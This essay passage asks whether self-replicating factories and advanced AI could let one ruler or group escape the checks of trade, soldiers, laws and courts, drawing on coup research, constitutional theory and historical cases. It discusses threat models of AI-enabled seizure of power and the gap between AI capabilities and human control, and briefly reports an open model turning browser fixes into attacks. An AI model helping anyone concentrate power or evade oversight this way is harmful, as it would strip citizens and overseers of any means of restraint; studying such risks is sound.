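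Treder and Gubrud probably overestimated how much trade promotes peace. Britain was Germany's best customer in 1913, and they were at war the next year. Dependence can also cause wars. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which stopped the supply in the summer of 1941. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade encourages peace when governments expect it to continue, and war when they expect to lose it. If Japan had been able to make its own fuel, it would have had one less reason to attack. Treder and Gubrud's argument about the danger of an arms race is stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether trade keeps the peace.

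### Hanson and the division of labour

Hanson thought that all these writers had underestimated how much people gain from one another. In *Dreams of Autarky*, he argued that people are rich because specialists in one place can supply the whole world, and that isolated regions grew more slowly in the past. He estimated that the world economy had been doubling about every fifteen years. If an isolated group doubled its output every thirty years, after sixty years the world economy would have grown sixteenfold and the group's fourfold. The group's output relative to the world's would have fallen by three quarters.

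Hanson also doubted that atomic precision would do as much as people expected. Manufacturing made up about 15 per cent of the economy, and its machines and other physical capital made up about 5 per cent. Atomic precision would directly reduce only the cost of that 5 per cent. To reduce the rest of the cost of manufacturing, a factory would have to run itself, including quality control, waste disposal and repairs, and he thought this required AI far beyond anything available in 2001.

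Hanson added, in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, that automated production need not be local. One group might automate the making of motors and another the making of chips, and they could ship these to each other. Yudkowsky replied that sending information costs almost nothing, yet an ordinary computer does its own calculations instead of sending them to specialised processors far away. That example is now out of date, because most people who use AI send their questions to data centres full of specialised chips.

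Yet Hanson conceded in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* that the first commercial or military power to have self-reproducing factories could gain a large, sudden and destabilising advantage. The size of that advantage would depend partly on how cheap production already was. Suppose a self-reproducing factory makes a drone for 100 dollars. If everyone else pays 10,000, the owner can afford a hundred times as many. If ordinary automated factories have already brought the price down to 200, the owner can afford only twice as many. A gradual fall in costs beforehand would therefore make the arrival of self-reproducing factories much less dangerous.

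Slower growth over decades would not protect anyone from a group that could win in three weeks, so Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing here about different lengths of time. Hanson's better argument is that no small group could get that far ahead. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. One failed team can't prove this, but Yudkowsky's scenario requires a team that can do without that community.

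### What AI has done to Hanson's argument

Hanson's 2001 predictions about AI were largely wrong. He thought copying human brains was the only approach with encouraging prospects of producing human-like AI soon. He also suggested that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before any single program could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. General models of this kind also write software and solve mathematical problems. They don't yet run whole factories, but it is now much harder to dismiss the idea of an automatic factory by arguing that the AI for it is far away.

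AI also weakens one reason for the division of labour. It takes a person years to become a chemist or an engineer, so a small community can't have every kind of expert. A group that could copy AI experts for the price of running them would rely less on other people's knowledge.

Other reasons for trade would remain. A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion, which is $2.50 a person if it serves the whole world but $2,000 a person if it serves an isolated country of ten million. Today's AI depends heavily on sharing such costs. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan's TSMC, which makes them with Dutch machines that contain German mirrors. So although Hanson was wrong about what software would be able to do, he has been right so far about what it takes to build it. A nanofactory that could make advanced chips would remove this dependence too, and its owner would then have both the experts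 and the factory.

### Prisco's small communities

Self-sufficiency could also protect the weak. In *Globalization and Open Source Nano Economy*, Prisco (2006) condemned Kaczynski's murders but accepted his complaint that people lose freedom when their lives depend on distant events. Prisco wanted communities to be free to live apart from the world economy without giving up modern medicine or goods. With nanofactories, a village could make what it needed from local materials. He also thought countries that produced their own solar energy would be harder to blackmail and less inclined to fight over fuel, and the Japanese case supports him.

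He saw that the village might still depend on whoever owned the designs. A company could sell a licence to make a medicine only a fixed number of times, and a hostile government could have the licence withdrawn until the village obeyed. He therefore wanted volunteers to write free designs for basic goods, as they already do for software.

Free designs would weaken economic power over the village, since a blockade fails against people who can feed themselves, but the designs would not stop an invading army. The invader could also get more feedstock and so build more weapons. If the free designs included weapons, they could even help a conqueror. Yudkowsky thought a lack of tested designs would be one of the main things holding back the first owner of self-replicating machines. Prisco's proposal is safest for things like clothes and water filters, and hardest to apply to useful things that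 are also dangerous, such as aircraft.

### Four years with the only atom bomb

The United States was the only country with atom bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not use them to rule the world, although some people wanted it to be much more forceful. Russell, for one, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

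The United States held back partly because it had few bombs. It had two at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. It also had only a few dozen bombers that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people, but that the attack alone would not stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe or make the Soviet Union surrender.

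The Americans were also unwilling to start another war. They had cut their armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.6 million in two years, and President Truman regarded the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians, to be used only as a last resort. In 1946 his government proposed to hand atomic weapons over to an international agency once an inspection system was working, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The American monopoly on the bomb did not much intimidate Stalin, who blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. Truman responded by flying in food and coal.

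The monopoly also ended sooner than American officials expected. The CIA had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953. But spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given the Soviets the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it.

So the first owner of a powerful weapon doesn't always try to dominate everyone else. But the bomb is a poor guide to nanofactories, because it could neither copy itself nor police a conquered city. The American stockpile took four years to grow 85-fold, whereas nanofactories that doubled daily would multiply that much in less than a week, and they could make guards as well as bombs. That would remove two of the reasons for American restraint, too few weapons and no means of occupying the enemy. The remaining reason, reluctance, would depend on who had the factories.

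A technology can spread beyond the first country to have it and still not reach most others. The Soviet Union built a nuclear bomb soon after the United States, but the bomb has spread slowly since, partly because a state needs enriched uranium or plutonium as well as a design. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 1997 Gubrud listed five declared nuclear powers, three undeclared ones (India, Israel and Pakistan), and North Korea as a possible ninth. Those nine are still the only countries with the bomb, and the United States and Russia own nearly nine tenths of the warheads.

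### How fast a lead in AI disappears

AI models are easier to copy than bombs. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Others keep the weights secret and let people use the model only through their own service. The time published models take to match the best secret ones is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts.

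In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models' scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best published model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that the leading secret model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American published model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

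Other tests give longer delays. *How far behind are open models?* estimated four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. On hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the lag had fallen from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October.

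These delays fit Hanson's expectation that knowledge leaks and keeps leads small, and they are much shorter than the four years of the atomic monopoly. But they are based only on models the public can use, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. They also depend on companies continuing to publish weights, which a government could forbid.

A 93-day lead puts the leader about 40 per cent ahead if its capabilities double every six months, but ahead by a factor of about 10,000 if they double every week, as they might if AI could rapidly improve itself. The short lags of 2026 are therefore reassuring only while progress is slow enough that 93 days doesn't matter much.

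A group without the most advanced AI can still do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that a published Chinese model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about 1,000 dollars each. Published models therefore spread some coercive power, or at least the means of sabotage. But publishing a model doesn't give anyone the chips to run it on a large scale. If a government has a thousand times as many chips as its opponents, it can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model, for instance to watch people or control drones. So even if everyone had the best model on the same day, the owners of the chips would have most of the power.

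## Whether laws and institutions can restrain concentrated force

Armies own nearly all the heavy weapons in their countries, yet many of them take orders from civilians who couldn't resist them by force. The political scientist Steve Saideman points out in *Democracy and Coups* that hardly anyone asked which candidate the generals preferred when George W. Bush and Al Gore disputed the American presidential election of 2000. Anyone who expects force to rule once machines have removed the checks on it needs to explain why armies don't already rule these countries.

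Laws and customs may restrain soldiers and rulers by themselves, or they may work only because soldiers can refuse orders, workers can strike and crowds can revolt. If they work only because of those checks, they would fail soon after the checks did. The nanotechnology argument depends on this assumption.

### Why most armies don't take over

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and almost exactly half succeeded. In Africa, attempts fell from an average of about four a year between 1960 and 2000 to about two a year over the next two decades. Soldiers then took power in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023, and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025.

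Rich countries have hardly any coups. John Londregan and Keith Poole estimated in 1990 that governments in the poorest countries were about twenty times as likely to be overthrown in a coup as governments in the richest. A shortage of weapons can't explain why coups are so rare in rich countries, because their soldiers are the best armed.

An army strong enough to defend a society is also strong enough to threaten it. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes this as the central concern of research on civilians and soldiers. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he treats civilians as employers and officers as employees, who may obey or quietly shirk. Officers obey when they expect the punishment for shirking to be worse than obeying. Samuel Huntington's older theory held that civilians keep control by letting officers run military affairs without interference. According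 to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that American civilians habitually interfered in those affairs during the Cold War but still kept control.

Feaver's theory explains why a reluctant general carries out a budget cut, but not why he leaves his post when the president dismisses him. Dismissal works only if other officers stop taking his orders, and the theory does not explain why they would. *Agency Theory*, a paper on African armies, reports that Feaver is pessimistic about using the theory where soldiers have no established habit of obeying civilians.

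Saideman gives some practical reasons why American officers don't attempt coups. They are fairly well paid, a coup is "a coin-flip at best", and a modern economy is hard to loot, because soldiers can seize a gold mine but not the skills of a software company's staff. But he thinks the main reason is that officers in established democracies don't consider a coup at all, much as people who get a bit hungry don't consider cannibalism. Replying to a reader, he guessed that in the United States, Canada and Western Europe this norm would now hold even without the incentives that once supported it.

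If he is right, a custom can outlive the checks that helped to create it. But nobody has been able to test his guess, because the practical obstacles to a coup have never gone away. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) explains that a small group can seize power quickly, but succeeds only if the rest of the government and the population soon accept it. ACOUP's *Collections* (2025), a historian's essay on the American military, argues that law similarly restrains armed people only as far as they collectively agree to it. The United States has gone two and a half centuries without a coup, but Feaver warned in an interview with the podcast Chalkboard Politics against treating its constitutional safeguards as permanent.

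Automation would also change how many people have to share the norm against coups. Suppose that 99 in 100 officers would never attempt a coup. If a coup needs sixty commanders, the country is almost perfectly safe from one. If one person controls an automated army and is replaced every year, the chance that at least one of the first fifty would attempt a coup is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent.

### Constitutions as agreed lines

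Elected rulers can break the law too. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argued that citizens can stop them only by acting together, and that this is hard because rulers seldom wrong everyone at once.

Suppose a ruler faces two groups, nobles and townspeople, who can depose him only if both resist. Each group has wealth of 8, resisting costs it 1, and the ruler wants to take 3 from each group he robs. If he robs both, each group is left with 5 if it gives in, 7 if both resist, and 4 if it resists alone, so each will resist only if it expects the other to. Robbing only the nobles is safer for him. The townspeople then have 8 if they stay out and 7 if they help the nobles, so they stay out, even though he may rob them the next year.

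The groups would do better if they promised to help each other. If the ruler robs one of them at random every year, each loses 1.5 a year on average. If they keep the promise, each loses 1 in a year when he tests it and nothing in a year when it deters him. But they must also agree on what counts as robbery, or one group may see a violation where the other sees a lawful tax. In Weingast's account, a constitution gives them a shared definition of what the ruler may not do.

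King John accepted Magna Carta in June 1215, disregarded it within 90 days, and was soon fighting a civil war, but the version Henry III issued in 1225 lasted. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, argue that a constitution is self-enforcing only if its limits are clear and public, both ruler and subjects gain from it, and it serves every group whose help a rebellion would need. The 1215 charter allowed 25 barons to seize the king's castles if he broke his word, so John had little reason to want it to survive. Henry's version omitted this power, and he received a tax in return for issuing it.

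Leeson and Suarez also mention a charter that failed. In 1201 King John confirmed the right of England's Jews, a small but economically important community, to own property and move freely about the kingdom. In 1290 Edward I expelled them all. A rebellion could succeed without the Jews, and the people whose support it needed had nothing to gain from defending them.

Advanced weapons could put most people in that position. Leeson and Suarez assume that citizens together may have more coercive power than their ruler. If his machines could defeat every group at once, it would no longer matter whether the groups agreed that he had exceeded his limits. The kind of constitution Weingast describes therefore makes retaliation far more effective but can't replace it.

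Constitutions often fail even without new weapons. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) report in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that most national constitutions last less than two decades. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge that the US Constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800 on every issue except slavery, over which the country later fought a civil war.

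In a milder version of the theory, people can uphold law without rebelling. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can do this by refusing to deal with those who break the law, provided that a trusted institution tells everyone what counts as a breach. They think this helps to explain why two decades of work to build the rule of law in poor countries largely failed. A country can copy another's courts without acquiring the expectations that make people obey them. But refusing to deal with lawbreakers hurts them only if they need the people who refuse, so law enforced this way would be weak against a self-sufficient ruler.

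The political scientist Terry Moe objects in *Power and Political Institutions* that economic theories of institutions start from voluntary exchange and never make power a basic part of the explanation. The objection is fair, since the strong can also impose rules on people who never agreed to them, as Edward I did when he expelled the Jews from England by royal edict in 1290.

### Armed men who profit from peace

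North, Wallis and Weingast (2006), in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, explain how force can be restrained even without the threat of rebellion by the ruled. They imagine two specialists in violence who live near each other. Neither dares to disarm, but they agree to respect each other's property, and they keep the agreement because both earn more from their land and people when they aren't fighting.

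Suppose each lord collects 100 a year in peacetime, and war halves the harvest. A lord who conquers his neighbour has twice the land at half the yield, so he still collects 100 and has risked his life. Once the land recovers, however, he would collect 200, which should tempt him to fight. In a footnote, North and colleagues accept that a lord would do better to conquer if he could be sure of facing no new rival, but add that "another specialist in violence always arises".

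Technology could upset this bargain in two ways. If machines farmed and fought precisely, war might not ruin the harvest. If the winner could watch everyone, he might find each new rival before the rival had an army. The restraint that North and colleagues describe depends on productive work and on rivals. According to the nanotechnology argument, both would disappear.

The same logic extends to favoured traders, priests and officials, who have a reason to support the arrangement because the two lords give them exclusive privileges. North and colleagues think most societies of the last 10,000 years have worked like this. In about two dozen countries, anyone can now found a company or a party, and open competition keeps order instead. The economist Michael Munger, writing for Econlib, says that rulers in such countries behave because someone else may replace them. He goes too far in thinking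 that smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, have made the state obsolete, because software can transfer a payment but can't remove an armed man from a house.

Dictators, too, often protect themselves by rewarding their soldiers. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* describes how rulers in countries such as Egypt and Pakistan have kept soldiers content with money and political power. Neglected armies, like Tunisia's, do less damage to a new democracy but leave it more exposed to a takeover by its own leader. In July 2021 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament, and soldiers kept its members out of the building. Automated forces might similarly leave a democracy exposed to its leader, because they would have no political ambitions that could lead them to obstruct a president.

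### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that both weak and strong states can threaten liberty. If a state is much weaker than society, nobody can stop feuds or enforce contracts, and if it is much stronger, it becomes despotic. Liberty survives in a corridor between the two, where state and society are about equally strong and each has to keep growing to match the other.

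*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) turns this theory into a chart. A language model lists the main events in a country's history, then scores the power of the state and of society from 0 to 10 in each period. A country is in the corridor when the two scores are close, and the corridor widens as both rise. For instance, if both scores started at 6 and automated policing raised the state's to 9, citizens would have to become much better organised to keep up. The chart makes the theory easy to discuss, but the scores presumably reflect what historians have already written, and they can't show that balance causes liberty.

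AI could push a country out of the corridor between a state that dominates its people and one too weak to govern. Officials could use it to watch and control people, or private groups could become too capable for the government to make them obey. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* warns mainly about a government too slow to adapt. It predicts that AI will dramatically change the costs of bargaining, monitoring and enforcement, and so displace institutions that Americans inherited from the early twentieth century.

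Whether the corridor is a separate check depends on what makes society strong. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) quotes Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's explanation that ordinary people eventually shared in the gains from industrial machines because workers and citizens organised and forced elites to share them. Those workers could stop the factories, and without that threat their unions would have had much less to bargain with. Voting, newspapers and lawsuits depend less directly on anyone's labour, but they still depend on officials accepting the results.

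### Madrid and Santiago

Spain's democratic constitution was just over two years old on 23 February 1981, when Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into parliament and took the deputies hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets of Valencia, and several other regional commanders hesitated. King Juan Carlos was commander-in-chief under the constitution, and conservative officers respected him because the dictator Francisco Franco had chosen him as successor. He telephoned the commanders that evening. After one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered them to defend the constitution. Tejero surrendered the next day. The Institute for State Effectiveness' *Spain From Dictatorship to Democracy and Poverty to Prosperity* (2019) attributes Spain's success in controlling its army to a thorough reorganisation of the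 forces and wide public support for the new order.

Chile's constitution dated from 1925, and its army had stayed out of government for most of the four decades before 1973. But by then Chileans bitterly disagreed about whether their socialist president, Salvador Allende, was obeying the constitution. On 22 August the Chamber of Deputies voted 81 to 47 that he was not, and called on the officers in his cabinet to end the violations. General Carlos Prats, who had kept the army loyal, resigned the next day. On 11 September the armed forces bombed the presidential palace. Augusto Pinochet then ruled until 1990, and his regime killed more than 3,000 people.

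These two cases fit Weingast's theory well, though they can't prove it. Spain's new constitution held while Chile's older one gave way, so age doesn't explain the difference. Most Spaniards agreed that Tejero had crossed a line, while many Chileans thought that Allende had crossed one first. In both countries, though, the result depended on what a few dozen commanders did.

If Spain's king had controlled an army of obedient machines in 1981, he could have ended Tejero's coup attempt in minutes, but he could also have carried out a coup himself. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Most of the soldiers refrained from using force, and 190 members got inside and voted to lift martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later. Machines that obeyed him might have kept the members out and prevented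 the vote. Automation could therefore protect a government from military coups while making everyone else more vulnerable to force by the government.

### Whether society will respond in time

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) warned that new technologies might make humans an endangered species. Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, arguing that he saw the technology clearly but overlooked the governments, courts, movements and markets that would redirect it.

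Brown and Duguid's best example was nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist had predicted that uranium would heat homes and run cars. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of their reply, they note that experts in 1974 still expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. Protests, regulation and cost kept the number to about 100. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable, but boycotts and lawsuits checked them within a few years.

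Brown and Duguid added that a warning, such as Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outrun food, can help people avoid the danger it describes. They also pointed out that exaggerated fears do harm, since Malthus's arithmetic had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. That caution applies to proposals for total surveillance as protection against nanotechnology.

Some of their reply is now out of date. They thought robots would lack common sense for a long time because machines couldn't learn in any significant way. Their examples also leave out weapons. Governments can build missiles without the consumer demand that a company needs to sell modified corn. While protests and costs were halting nuclear power plants, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen by more than four fifths, largely because governments negotiated and the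 Cold War ended. Social forces can restrain weapons, but in this case they took forty years to begin reducing the number.

A fast change might not allow so much time. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. If AI capabilities doubled every six months, they would grow about 200-fold in that time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, which widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than that capacity. The paper cautions that there is no agreed way to measure either, and that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that controls are inadequate.

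However, laws might only need to settle who controls automated forces before those forces replace soldiers, rather than keep pace with every improvement. While the government still needs taxpayers and troops, a legislature could refuse to pay for armed machines unless several independent officials must approve any orders given to them. A later ruler might try to repeal this rule, but he would at least have to succeed before he could use the machines alone.

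### Courts, councils and suppliers that refused

Institutions have already limited some coercive uses of AI, and companies have refused others.

| Who set the limit | What it concerned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | A Pentagon contract to analyse drone video | Other firms took over the work, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025 |
| Court of Appeal in London, 2020 | Live facial recognition by South Wales Police | The force rewrote its rules and resumed |
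| San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, 2022 | Police robots that could kill | The board withdrew its approval after a week of protest |
| Germany's Constitutional Court, 2023 | Laws in two states on automated analysis of police data | The state of Hesse passed a narrower law and kept its system |
| Microsoft, 2025 | An Israeli army unit's use of its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians | The unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere |

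Most of these limits changed how a government used the technology or who supplied it, but did not end its use. They still had some value. The South Wales police had left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, and the court made the force set written rules for both. But governments obeyed these courts out of habit, so the courts never had to find out what would happen if one refused.

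The largest dispute so far began when the US Defense Department asked AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the department and said it contained similar protections. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

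The company could refuse because it owned something the government wanted, and the judge could protect it because officials still followed court orders. But the department had other suppliers, and one company's refusal restrains a government only if the others refuse too or can't do the work. A government that trained its own models wouldn't need any company's agreement.

A law can bind every supplier at once, but legislators often exempt the most powerful users. The AI Act restricts live facial recognition by European police in public places to a short list of purposes, such as finding kidnap victims and preventing terrorist attacks. The Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.
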